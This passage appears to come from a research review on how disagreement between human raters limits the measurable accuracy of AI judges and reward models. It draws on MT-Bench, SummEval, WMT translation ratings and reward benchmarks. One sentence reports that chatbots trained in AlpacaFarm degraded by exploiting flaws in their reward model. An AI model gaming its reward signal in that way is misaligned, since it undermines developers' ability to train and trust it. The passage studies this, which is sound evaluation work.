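Two peer reviewers judging a wide range of work put a random pair of papers or proposals in the same order about 56% to 60% of the time. This range includes pairs of nearly equal quality, which many preference datasets leave out, so the older chatbot figures need adjusting before they can be compared with it.

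MT-Bench reports enough detail to adjust for ties. On the first part, there were 721 pairs of human votes on the same comparison, and in 479 of them both people picked a side. Agreement among those 479 was 81%, but if everyone who called a tie had tossed a coin instead, overall agreement would have been about 71%. The same adjustment to the five raters of 2026 gives at most 70%. People therefore seem to agree more about chatbot answers than about papers, but the difference is smaller than the headline figures suggest, and in MultiPref there is hardly any.

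The best-supported explanation for why agreement varies is how much the answers differ. MT-Bench included both the strongest model of its day and weak ones, and GPT-4 agreed with people 70% of the time when the models were closely matched and nearly 100% of the time when they were most unequal. In the summary project, OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model, and about 80% of the time when one came from a model and the other from a person. Agreement also varies with the type of task. In *HREF* (2024), a test of instruction following with four screened raters per pair, a rater agreed with the others between 59.5% and 74.3% of the time, depending on which of the eleven categories the task belonged to.

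Raters probably also agree more because the material is short. They can check a summary of under 48 tokens (a few dozen words) against every line of the post, while a reviewer of a research paper may never reach the faulty proof. OpenAI's researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, which fits the idea that one of them had often overlooked something at first. As at ICLR, though, people who discuss their judgments can also come to agree without learning anything.

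Shared instructions are the third likely cause. The summary contractors had written guidelines that put a summary's faithfulness to the post above its style, a chat room for questions, and regular feedback. Peer reviewers mostly decide for themselves how to weigh a new idea against a weak experiment. *Safe RLHF* (2023) comes closest to testing the effect of the question. Crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. This raises the upper limit on the ceiling from 74% to 81% for helpfulness and 79% for safety. However, separate questions don't resolve all of the disagreement, because the developer, instead of the raters, then has to decide how much helpfulness to trade for safety.

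The peer review estimate of r1, between 0.2 and 0.4, is therefore a reasonable first guess for open-ended prompts with lightly trained raters and no filtering. The recent datasets in the table fall between 0.24 and 0.49. The estimate is too low for trained raters who compare short texts, or for tests that compare strong models with weak ones. The arithmetic and the effect of range restriction also apply to chatbot comparisons, but figures that depend on an acceptance rate, such as the 50% of accepted NeurIPS papers that a second committee rejected, do not.

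### What raters disagree about

When two people disagree, often one calls a tie and the other prefers one of the answers. This accounts for 63% of the disagreements in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, and the vote counts for the first part of MT-Bench imply about two thirds. Two people prefer opposite answers less often, in about 16% of all pairs of verdicts in the 2026 data and 13% in MT-Bench.

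Zhang and colleagues called a pair of answers "diverging" if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were diverging, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers labelled 50 diverging pairs from each dataset with the likely causes of the disagreement. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

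| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task: both answers fit a valid reading of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style: taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style: technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
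| Refusal because the model lacks the ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors, including invented facts | 14% | 24% |

More careful rating would mainly reduce disagreements caused by errors. If one rater notices an invented fact and the other misses it, checking would help them agree that it is there, although they might still differ over how much it matters. On these figures, more careful rating alone could resolve at most 14% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

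The other causes call for decisions by someone else. A user could clarify an underspecified task. A developer could settle most arguments about refusals with a written policy. The developer could also settle questions of style, for instance by telling raters to prefer the shorter of two adequate answers, but the labels would then record the developer's taste instead of the raters'. The ceiling would rise, but a judge that reached it would predict users' preferences less accurately.

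Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences and not noise, but their evidence does not fully support this. Their labels describe how the two answers differ, which is a good guide to what raters might have disagreed about. But no rater judged the same pair twice, so there is no way to tell whether a rater who chose the longer answer would choose it again. The researchers also agreed only moderately on the labels, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

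Repeated judgments suggest that people often change their minds about which answer is better. When the raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their comparisons, they preferred the same answer 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time if they had called it slightly better. The sample was small, and the comparisons concerned a chatbot's use of personal memories. But if raters of ordinary answers change their minds nearly as often, much of the disagreement about length and format comes from people who have no firm view.

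### Predicting the spread of opinion

A standard reward model scores two answers and converts the difference into a probability that people will prefer the first. Zhang and colleagues found that such models favoured one answer about as strongly on pairs where raters' preferences diverged as on pairs where raters agreed. Results were similar for a language model acting as a judge on MultiPref, which picked a winner for 73.8% of diverging pairs and 73.1% of pairs with a clear human preference. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often for diverging pairs (57.3%) than for pairs with a clear preference (64.6%).

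Some argue that an ideal judge would call a tie when raters disagree about which answer is better. Whether that is right depends on the judge's job. If the judge has to match a rater's choice, calling a tie would lower its accuracy. But if its verdicts are used to train a chatbot and raters split 60 to 40, always naming a winner teaches the chatbot to ignore what 40% of raters prefer.

Their alternative is a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each answer's reward, and treats the difference between two answers' rewards as normally distributed. The area under the curve between −0.5 and 0.5 is the predicted share of raters who will call a tie. The areas between 0.5 and 1.5 in either direction are the shares who will slightly prefer one answer, and the areas beyond 1.5 are the shares who will strongly prefer one. Training adjusts the means and variances until these shares resemble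 the real votes.

On MultiPref, this model picked the preferred answer 66.4% of the time, against 66.3% for the best model with a single number. The theory predicts no improvement, because knowing the size of a majority does not change which answer to pick. Both models are also close to the rough ceiling of 67% for this dataset, so there was little room to improve.

The new model was better than the comparable standard model at recognising strongly contested pairs. Given one contested and one uncontested pair, it rated the contested one as more divisive 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the standard model, which is slightly worse than chance. An accuracy of 61.5% is useful for sorting thousands of pairs, but much too low to predict whether people will disagree about a particular one.

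A normal distribution has a single peak, so it cannot represent a split between people who love an answer and people who hate it. The model in *Diffusion Reward Models* assumes no particular shape. It refines random noise step by step into a reward, and repeating this many times produces a distribution that can have several peaks. When these distributions were compared with repeated human ratings, they had more peaks where people disagreed more, though two peaks do not prove that there are two lasting groups.

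Disagreement can also matter for predicting how training will go. When *AlpacaFarm* trained chatbots on human preferences, their answers improved at first and then got worse as the chatbots exploited flaws in the reward model. The paper's full simulation, which used 13 different simulated raters and reversed a quarter of their verdicts at random, reproduced this decline. A single GPT-4 judge agreed with people about as well as the full simulation did, but training on its consistent verdicts showed no decline, so a developer who tested only with that judge would have trained for too long.

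Many uses still need one ranking. A chatbot has to send one answer, a leaderboard has to put one model first, and the usual training methods need a single number to increase. Even *Diffusion Reward Models* averages its samples into one score for standard training and benchmarks. *HelpSteer2-Preference* leaves out contested pairs because nobody can say with confidence which answer people prefer, and a model trained on them may learn noise. In OpenAI's work on summaries, however, removing low-confidence labels, or contractors who agreed less with the others, generally did not improve the reward models and often made them worse.

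A developer can serve both purposes by keeping every vote and computing the majority when needed, whereas storing only the majority permanently loses the individual votes. Choosing which pairs to test on is harder. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing general ability only on prompts where people largely agree. They used a distributional reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades responses to real user requests. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the grader always preferred compliance. In six others, a model asked the user what they meant, and it lost five times. Removing such prompts would raise the benchmark's accuracy ceiling and stop it from penalising models for a defensible policy, but the benchmark would no longer test how models handle requests that divide people.

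## Experts and crowdworkers rating the same summaries: a ceiling for which people?

A ceiling estimated from one group of raters applies only to that group. Developers often have labels from a single group, so they can't see how much a judge's score would change if they used another group's labels. *SummEval* (2020), a collection of ratings of machine-written news summaries, allows this comparison because experts and crowdworkers scored the same summaries and the researchers kept the two sets of scores separate.

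Sixteen systems each summarised the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored each of the 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities: coherence, consistency with the facts in the article, fluency, and relevance (how well the summary selected important content). The experts had all written about automatic summarisation, two in conference papers and one in an undergraduate thesis. The crowdworkers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and had good records on at least 10,000 earlier tasks. Both groups had the same instructions, but the experts also did a second round, in which they could see each other's scores and rechecked their own where they differed widely.

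The correlation between the two panels' average scores was close to zero. Narayanan examined how this affects the measured performance of an AI judge. Six language models from the Qwen2.5 family, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), scored every summary. The table gives correlations for the largest model and, for comparison, between people.

| Quality | Judge with experts' average | Judge with crowd's average | Experts' average with crowd's average | One crowdworker with the other four |
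|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The judge looks fairly good when its scores are compared with the experts' labels and useless when they are compared with the crowd's. A weak judge probably doesn't explain the poor match with the crowd, because the experts predicted the crowd's scores no better than the judge did. From the smallest model to the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

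### Why correcting for noise does not help

The crowd's scores were not random, since each crowdworker's scores correlated well with the others'. For coherence, panel reliability was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd, so the ceilings on a judge's correlation are 0.89 and 0.91. The usual correction for rater noise divides the judge's correlation by the ceiling, √rk:

experts: 0.568 / 0.890 = 0.64

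crowd: 0.030 / 0.911 = 0.03

With panels this reliable, the correction raises any correlation by only about 10%, so a correlation near zero stays near zero. Under the normal model, these figures imply that the judge, choosing between two random summaries, would agree with the experts' average 69% of the time (the ceiling is 85%) and with the crowd's average 51% of the time (the ceiling is 86%).

Both ceilings are correct, but the crowdworkers share something different from what the experts share. Removing the noise in both panels' averages gives an estimate of how closely the two are related:

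correlation between the panels' shared qualities = 0.040 / √(0.792 × 0.829) = 0.05

A judge that perfectly reproduced what the experts' ratings have in common would therefore correlate with the crowd's average rating at only about 0.045 for coherence and less than 0.09 for each of the other three qualities. So a judge could not get close to the crowd's ceiling by predicting experts better.

A score far below the ceiling normally suggests a weak model, as in Cumlin's speech example. Here the correlation is close to zero even if the model is capable and the labels are reliable, because the model and the labels measure different things.

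### What each panel's scores depend on

Narayanan also calculated how much of the variance in each panel's average scores depends on which system wrote the summary and how much on which article it summarises. Even random scores would produce some apparent dependence, because averages of small groups differ by chance. The ranges below cover the four qualities.

| | Variance explained by the system | Variance explained by the article |
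|---|---|---|
| Experts | 18% to 34% | 5% to 23% |
| Crowdworkers | 0.6% to 1.2% | 11% to 16% |
| Largest AI judge | 32% to 45% | 13% to 18% |
| Expected from random scores | 0.9% | 6.2% |

Only the experts' scores separate the systems. The crowd's scores vary with the source article, so they partly reflect something common to all sixteen summaries of it, which does not help a benchmark rank summarisation systems.

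But the article being summarized accounts for little of the crowdworkers' agreement. For coherence, it explains about 7% of the variance in their average score beyond what chance would produce, while 83% of that variance is shared among crowdworkers. About three quarters of the variance must therefore come from features of individual summaries that crowdworkers agreed about and experts ignored. Nobody has identified these features, but length is not one of them, since its correlation with the crowd's scores never exceeded 0.09. *SummEval* suggests that crowdworkers let a general impression influence all four scores, but the crowd's overall scores correlated with the experts' overall scores at only 0.07.

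The same pattern would appear if someone had mistakenly attached the crowdworkers' ratings to the wrong summaries of the right articles. The crowdworkers would still agree with one another, and their scores would still vary by article, but the scores would neither separate the systems nor match the experts' scores. Narayanan checked the data by reproducing published agreement statistics for each panel, but this error would not change those statistics. One example in *SummEval* is weak evidence against such an error. For a factually correct summary that repeated phrases, the experts lowered the fluency score and the crowdworkers lowered the consistency score, perhaps because the crowdworkers noticed the repetition but penalized it under the wrong criterion.

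Which panel looks more reliable also depends on whether raters are compared on individual summaries or on whole systems. On the relevance of individual summaries, two crowdworkers agreed slightly more than two experts, with an r1 of 0.48 against 0.45. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) compared how *SummEval*'s raters ranked whole systems on relevance, and found much higher agreement among the experts.

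There is some reason to trust the experts' rankings of systems more than the crowdworkers'. The experts gave high scores to models trained on large amounts of text, such as BART (average coherence 4.18), and low scores to some earlier systems (2.28 for one of them). This fits what most researchers believe about progress in the field, though the experts belonged to it and may have shared its assumptions.

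The experts' agreement also depended partly on the procedure. Krippendorff's alpha among the experts was 0.41 after the first round, lower than the crowd's 0.49, and rose to 0.71 after they saw each other's scores. If alpha is treated as single-rater reliability, the ceiling for a panel of three experts rises from 0.82 to 0.94 between the rounds. Some of that rise may be conformity, as with discussion at ICLR. Conformity among experts can't explain why the crowd's scores fail to separate the systems, but because the two groups followed different procedures, the study can't show whether expertise itself caused the gap.

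The study also covers only one dataset, one family of models and one prompt template. Repeating it on other datasets is difficult. Narayanan checked 13 that researchers use to test AI judges, and only *SummEval* allowed a comparison of two panels on both individual items and the systems that produced them.

### Professional translators and competition ratings

Machine translation offers an earlier case with more than one rating method. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) collected new ratings of translations from WMT 2020, an annual competition. It covered ten sets of translations from English into German, three of them by humans, and ten from Chinese into English, two of them by humans. Professional translators marked the errors in each sentence. A major error usually took five points off the score, a minor one took off one point, and a badly garbled sentence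 lost 25.

Crowdworkers and a separate group of professionals scored the translations from 0 to 6. The table compares the ranking from each group's scores with the ranking based on the professionals' error marks. The rank correlations are calculated from the published rankings and are imprecise because each covers about ten translations.

| Raters and method | English to German | Chinese to English |
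|---|---|---|
| WMT's official ratings | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| Crowdworkers, scores from 0 to 6 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Professional translators, scores from 0 to 6 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Crowdworkers and professionals ranked Chinese-to-English translations quite differently even though they used the same scale, so it mattered who the raters were. In the official WMT ratings, also by crowdworkers, one human translation came last of nine, but the professionals rated it above every machine translation.

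The German results show that the procedure matters too. WMT's raters for German were researchers and translators, yet their ranking was further from the professionals' than the crowdworkers' was. Their better qualifications evidently did not make up for WMT's procedure, which yielded fewer than one usable rating for every two segments of text and had different systems rated on different documents.

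Freitag and colleagues also tested the automatic metrics entered in the competition. When only machine translations were ranked, the metrics agreed more with the professionals than with WMT's raters. Kendall's tau averaged 0.64 with the professionals and 0.44 with WMT's raters for German, and 0.44 and 0.31 for English. This resembles the *SummEval* result, but it reversed when human translations were added. The average correlation with the professionals dropped to 0.12 for German and 0.16 for English, below the 0.39 and 0.43 with WMT's raters. The professionals strongly preferred human translations, and the metrics did not reflect that preference. So which group a judge appears to agree with more can also depend on the items being ranked.

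### When several ratings are defensible

Two groups can hold the same views and still give different labels, because most rating forms make raters pick one answer even when an item has more than one they would consider reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies such items.

Suppose 30% of people think a comment can only be called toxic, 30% think it can only be called harmless, and 40% would accept either answer. If those 40% all choose "toxic", the vote is 70 to 30 for toxic. A judge with the same spread of views might choose "harmless" whenever it would accept either answer. It would then answer "harmless" 70% of the time, and its majority verdict would count as an error. If the form let raters tick every answer they found reasonable, both the people and the judge would tick each answer 70% of the time.

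An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), proves that forced choices cannot reveal how many raters would have accepted several answers, even if nobody makes a mistake. To measure that, the form needs a separate option for each combination of answers that a rater might find reasonable. Saravanan and colleagues have a similar result, that a forced choice hides whether raters see a tie.

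Noise correction can make this problem harder to see. If everyone in a pool resolves doubt in the same direction, that habit counts as shared quality and raises the ceiling. In the earlier version's simulations, which judge came out best depended less on random mistakes by human raters than on differences in how people and judges resolved doubt. Those mistakes affect all the judges in much the same way, while each judge has its own habit when in doubt.

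The final study covered 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using sets of reasonable answers, though a typical loss would be smaller. A developer can easily avoid much of the problem by adding a "both are reasonable" option to the form.

### Judges look better on contested items

Disagreement between raters can also make an AI judge look better than it is. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which five people had judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. They compared the human majority with the majority of 20 answers from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, measuring agreement with Krippendorff's alpha.

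| Sentence pairs | Between people | Between the human and model majorities |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed (58% of pairs) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Fewer than four agreed (16% of pairs) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The model seems to match people over all the pairs. Elangovan and colleagues call this an illusion that comes from the contested pairs, because the model falls well behind on pairs where people agree. Their example is a judge that answers at random. When two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, any third answer must match one of them, so even a random judge agrees with people as well as they agree with each other.

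The comparison on unanimous pairs makes the model look worse than it is. People agree perfectly on those pairs only because the researchers selected them for perfect agreement, and a sixth person would probably have dissented on some of them. The overall comparison makes the model look better than it is. A majority contains less noise than a single answer, so a good judge should agree with the human majority much more than two individuals agree with each other. The model's score of 0.72, against 0.70 for people, is therefore weak evidence that it is as good as a person.

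The models' errors on unanimous items are more informative than either comparison, because disagreement between raters can explain few of them. Claude contradicted the unanimous verdict on 11% of those sentence pairs. In the paper's results for three pairs of chatbots from MT-Bench, at least three people all agreed on 51 comparisons, and GPT-4 gave the same verdict on about 40 of them, or 78%. The sample is small, but it suggests that GPT-4 had room to improve where the ceiling should have been high.

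Even after contested items are separated from clear ones, we still have to decide whose agreement makes an item clear. Five crowdworkers might all rate a summary highly when three experts would all mark it down. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) predicts how safe people will find the places shown in images. It carefully describes its ceiling as a limit on agreement "against the present reference under the study's sampling design". Its predictions had a correlation of 0.26 with the average rating, against a ceiling of 0.74. The gap shows that the model misses much of what these raters agree on, but it doesn't show whether other pedestrians would agree with them.

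A noise ceiling limits agreement with one pool of raters under one procedure. It doesn't measure whether those raters are right. To check this for summaries, a developer could look for evidence outside the ratings, for example by testing whether people who read only a highly rated summary can answer questions about the article.

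## What scores on reward benchmarks can show

Developers compare AI judges on reward benchmarks, which are collections of prompts, each with a set of answers and one marked as correct. Disagreement between people limits a judge's score only if the marking depends on human opinion. Where a program can check the answers, a perfect judge would score 100%, apart from labelling errors.

The table covers four widely used benchmarks. The RewardBench score is the highest among the open models in the paper that introduced the benchmark, and later models have scored higher. The scores for the other three come from a comparison that Wang and colleagues published in September 2026 alongside their diffusion reward model. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B has the highest score in that comparison on all three. The comparison leaves out the strongest language models of 2026, which may well do better.

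| Benchmark | What decides the correct answer | What keeps a perfect judge below 100% | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (2024) | How the pair was built, plus a human check | Labelling errors, and voter noise in some older data | 89.0% |
| RewardBench 2 (2025) | Different methods in six domains | Labelling errors | 78.2%, mostly choosing one answer from four |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations (2024), votes | One user's vote | Voter noise | 70.6% |
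| Preference Proxy Evaluations, checkable answers | Answer keys and programs | Labelling errors | 75.1% |
| JudgeBench | Objective correctness | Labelling errors | 73.4% |

### How the benchmarks get their labels

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduces RewardBench, which is built from pairs of answers in which one is worse for a reason that people can verify. Some pairs compare working code with code that has a bug, and others compare GPT-4 Turbo's answers with those of a much weaker model. A good reward model should therefore choose the better answer in every pair.

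RewardBench also includes four older collections of human preferences, which together get half the weight of any other section because they are noisy and their tasks are loosely defined. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on such data at 60% to 70%, citing disagreement between annotators. But they treat the agreement rate as the ceiling, and if two annotators agree 65% of the time, the ceiling can be as high as 77%. In their own results, several reward models averaged about 75% across the four collections.

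New annotators often disagree with RewardBench's labels. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked three annotators to compare a sample of the benchmark's pairs, without allowing ties. The annotators matched the labels 74.8% of the time on helpfulness and 89.1% on harmlessness. On the hard chat questions they matched 72.4%, while the open model that led the original RewardBench results scored 76.8% on that section. Many of these questions come with a polished answer to a slightly different question, so the annotators may have missed the flaw. If so, their agreement rate does not limit the score of a judge that detects it.

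*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. In five of its six domains, the judge must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

| Domain | Prompts | How the builders labelled answers | Best score among leading judges, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree | 82.9% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checks the instruction | 55.3% |
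| Mathematics | 183 | Majority voting, then a check by hand | 81.1% |
| Safety | 450 | A language model applied written rules | 96.9% |
| Focus | 495 | Bad answers respond to an altered prompt | 97.6% |
| Ties | 102 | A check by hand | 88.3% |

Rater noise cannot explain the lowest score in this table, because a program checks whether an answer obeys an instruction such as avoiding the letter "u". Judges do much better on safety, a subject on which people disagree a great deal, but Malik and colleagues tried to avoid contested cases.

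Picking the good answer from four is also harder than picking it from two. If a judge's scores for good and bad answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, 78% accuracy with four answers corresponds to about 90% with two. The best score on RewardBench 2 therefore reflects better judgment than 78% on a pairwise benchmark would.

The overall RewardBench 2 score is a plain average of six domains, so the 102 prompts in Ties count as much as the 495 in Focus. Each Ties prompt has several equally good answers, such as the colours of the rainbow, and a judge has to rank all of them above the wrong ones. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves Ties out because it does not suit the study's setup. Leaving Ties out of the 2025 results would move Claude 3.7 Sonnet from seventh place to first, so RewardBench 2 scores from different studies may not be comparable.

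Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has two parts with very different ceilings. For one part, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Each pair of answers has one vote, and the accuracy figure leaves out ties.

The other part of PPE has 2,555 prompts from exams and tests with checkable answers, and 32 attempts at each prompt by the same model. For the accuracy score, a judge chooses between a correct attempt and an incorrect one. An attempt can reach the right answer by luck despite nonsensical reasoning, and a judge that prefers a better-reasoned wrong answer is then marked wrong. Frick and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding most prompts on which fewer than 10% of attempts were correct.

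JudgeBench applies the same idea to general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. One model writes both answers in each pair and only one answer is correct (*FastGuide*, 2026), so a judge cannot succeed by recognising the stronger model's style. Because JudgeBench has only 620 pairs, a score of 73.4% is uncertain by about 3.5 points in either direction.

Between the 2024 and 2026 comparisons, the best PPE score rose from 68.6% to 70.6% on votes and from 69% to 75.1% on checkable answers. A low ceiling on votes could explain the smaller gain on votes, but so could training that concentrated on correctness.

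### Why one vote per pair is not enough

PPE has no repeat votes on its pairs, so the ceiling on accuracy for them is unknown. Estimates from other chatbot data range from about 66% to 90%, so a score of 70.6% could be near the ceiling or well below it.

More recent votes from Chatbot Arena raise the same problem. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of ranking chatbots that relies partly on a reward model, so it tests two reward models against users' votes, excluding ties. One belongs to LM Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, and was trained on over five million human preferences. The other is the Skywork model that leads the table of benchmarks above.

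| Prompts | Pairs | LM Arena's model | Skywork model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Other expert knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |

The lead in mathematics is too large to be chance, even though the 95% interval from 120 pairs is about 80% to 92%. Voters may agree more about mathematics because they can check the answer, which would raise the ceiling. Or LM Arena's model may be better at mathematics than at other subjects.

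A simple model of voter noise shows why these votes cannot settle the matter. Let a be the judge's true accuracy, the share of pairs on which it picks the answer that most voters would prefer. Let η be the chance that a voter picks the other answer, and suppose that it is the same for every pair. The judge matches the vote when both pick the more popular answer or both pick the less popular one:

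observed accuracy = a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η

The 74.2% score on everyday requests could come from a perfect judge if individual voters depart from the majority 26% of the time, from a judge with a true accuracy of 90% if they do so 20% of the time, or from a judge with a true accuracy of 74.2% if they never do. Collecting more pairs with one vote each would make the score more precise but would not separate the judge's true accuracy (a) from the noise rate (η).

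A second, independent vote on the same pairs supplies the missing equation. Two voters agree with probability A = (1 − η)² + η², which gives

η = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

a = (observed accuracy − η) / (1 − 2η)

Suppose a judge scores 74%. If two voters agree on 82% of pairs, the error rate η of the votes is 10% and the judge's true accuracy is 80%. If they agree on only 68%, η is 20% and the true accuracy is 90%. The developer does not need a second vote on every pair. With 2,000 second votes, the estimate of 90% would be uncertain by about two points either way, plus the error in the judge's own score.

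Real noise varies from pair to pair, and two votes per pair show only its average effect. With 68% agreement, the pairwise bound puts the ceiling between 68% and 80%. A judge that scores 74% rules out a ceiling below 74%. Three or more votes per pair would show how the noise varies across pairs.

Chatbot Arena has a further difficulty because the voter also wrote the prompt. Another person voting on the same answers may disagree because they don't know what the user wanted, so their vote is not a true repeat of the first. Asking the original user to vote again a few weeks later would be closer to a true repeat, but it would measure only how often users change their minds.

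Single votes can still show that a judge has room to improve. Over all 891 pairs in the table, LM Arena's model matched 75% of votes and the Skywork model matched 62%. A judge can beat the ceiling only by luck, so the ceiling on these pairs is probably at least about 75%. If so, voter noise cannot account for about 13 of the 38 points by which the Skywork model fell short of 100%.

Noise also matters much less when a developer wants to rank chatbots rather than judge each pair. The best judge in PPE's 2024 results, an ensemble of language models, agreed with only 68.6% of the votes, but its ranking of 20 chatbots correlated at 0.965 with the voters' ranking. Each chatbot appears in about 1,600 pairs, enough for the noise in individual votes to mostly cancel out.

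### When noisy labels still rank judges correctly

The formula for observed accuracy is a straight line in a:

observed accuracy = η + (1 − 2η)a

If the wrong labels fall at random, a better judge still gets a higher expected score as long as the share of wrong labels, η, is below one half. With η = 0.2, judges with true accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 have expected scores of 0.74 and 0.68, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 percentage points to 6.

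A smaller gap takes more data to detect. If both judges are tested on the same pairs, the number of pairs needed grows by a factor of about (10/6)², or 2.8. For two judges that disagree on a fifth of pairs, an 80% chance of detecting the difference takes about 430 pairs instead of about 150. Testing the judges on separate sets of pairs is much less efficient, and the noise then multiplies the number needed by 4.6.

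The formula also applies to labelling errors in a checkable benchmark. If 5% of JudgeBench's labels were wrong at random, the leading score of 73.4% would correspond to a true accuracy of 76%. Labelling errors could explain the whole shortfall from 100% only if more than a quarter of the labels were wrong, which seems very unlikely for answers that can be checked objectively.

Label errors can change which of two judges scores higher if the errors are not random. In each row below, 20% of labels are wrong and the judges' true accuracies are 90% and 80%.

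| Where the wrong labels fall | Score of the 90% judge | Score of the 80% judge |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly, at random | 74% | 68% |
| Only on close pairs | 74% | 76% |
| Where the worse answer is longer | 74% | 92% |

For the middle row, suppose that voters all agree on half of the pairs and split 60 to 40 on the rest. The 90% judge is equally accurate on both halves, while the 80% judge is right on 99% of the clear pairs and 61% of the close ones. The 80% judge scores higher because single votes on close pairs are nearly random, so getting those pairs right adds little to a judge's score. Scoring against the majority of many votes per pair would rank the judges correctly.

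More votes do not help in the last row, where voters share a taste for length and choose the worse answer on a fifth of the pairs because it is longer. The 90% judge ignores length and loses most of the points on those pairs. The 80% judge shares the voters' taste, so it is right on only 20% of those pairs and on 95% of the others. It still scores 92%, because agreeing with the voters' mistakes counts as correct. Similarly, a benchmark whose voters come mainly from one group can favour a judge with that group's tastes.

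PPE's checkable answers show that length can be a bad guide to correctness. A baseline that favours longer answers picked the correct one 46% of the time overall. On a set of programming problems it did so 31% of the time, so voters who reward length there would usually be rewarding incorrect code.

Reward models' errors are not random either. Li and colleagues used each of their two reward models to rank 18 chatbots on 500 everyday prompts, and the two rankings correlated at only 0.25. If the Skywork model's extra mistakes had been random, they would mostly have cancelled out over so many prompts, and the rankings would have been similar. More likely, the model gives some chatbots' answers consistently inflated scores.

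### Leaving out disputed pairs

Benchmark builders often remove pairs on which people disagree. This raises the ceiling but changes what the benchmark measures. Raters preferred opposite responses in 45.6% of the MultiPref pairs that Wang and colleagues analysed, so keeping only undisputed pairs would discard nearly half of them.

Filtering would do little harm if noise were the same on every pair. With a noise rate of 20%, all four voters would agree on 41% of pairs, and only 0.4% of those would have the wrong label. The pairs kept would be a random sample of the original pairs, with a ceiling of 99.6% instead of 80%.

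In practice, people disagree mostly about close pairs, so filtering leaves a much easier test. In the example with equal numbers of clear and close pairs, a filter that requires four unanimous votes leaves a test with 87% clear pairs. The judge with a true accuracy of 90% then scores 88%, and the judge with 80% scores 93%, so the filter removes most of the noise but more than doubles the worse judge's lead.

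A developer who wants to catch obvious failures in a chatbot can reasonably test judges only on pairs where one answer is clearly better. But training often requires a judge to choose between two answers from the same model, which tend to be similar in quality, and accuracy on clear pairs is weak evidence of how well it does that.

Leaving out ties has a similar effect. The accuracy figures for PPE's votes and for Li and colleagues' test cover only pairs where the voter preferred one answer, so they do not show how a judge behaves when both answers are equally good. The Ties domain in RewardBench 2 partly fills this gap with questions that have several correct answers.

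A judge can also leave out pairs itself. Wang and colleagues let their reward model skip the 30% of decisions in which it had the least confidence. Its accuracy on *RMB*'s helpfulness pairs rose from 80.8% to 88.1%, so it was right on only about 64% of the pairs it skipped. In practice, a developer can send these doubtful cases to a person. But a benchmark that dropped those pairs for everyone would give this model an unfair advantage, because other judges have trouble with different pairs.

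### Whether the ceiling matters for training

A noisy benchmark of human preferences can be more useful for choosing a reward model than a benchmark with a higher ceiling that measures something else. Frick and colleagues trained copies of one chatbot with nine reward models, and Chatbot Arena's users compared the results in 12,190 votes. Accuracy on PPE's noisy human votes predicted the users' preferences better than any measure based on checkable answers. RewardBench has a much higher ceiling, but its scores were negatively correlated with those preferences. Nine reward models is a small sample, and PPE's votes also came from Chatbot Arena, so they would be expected to predict later votes there.

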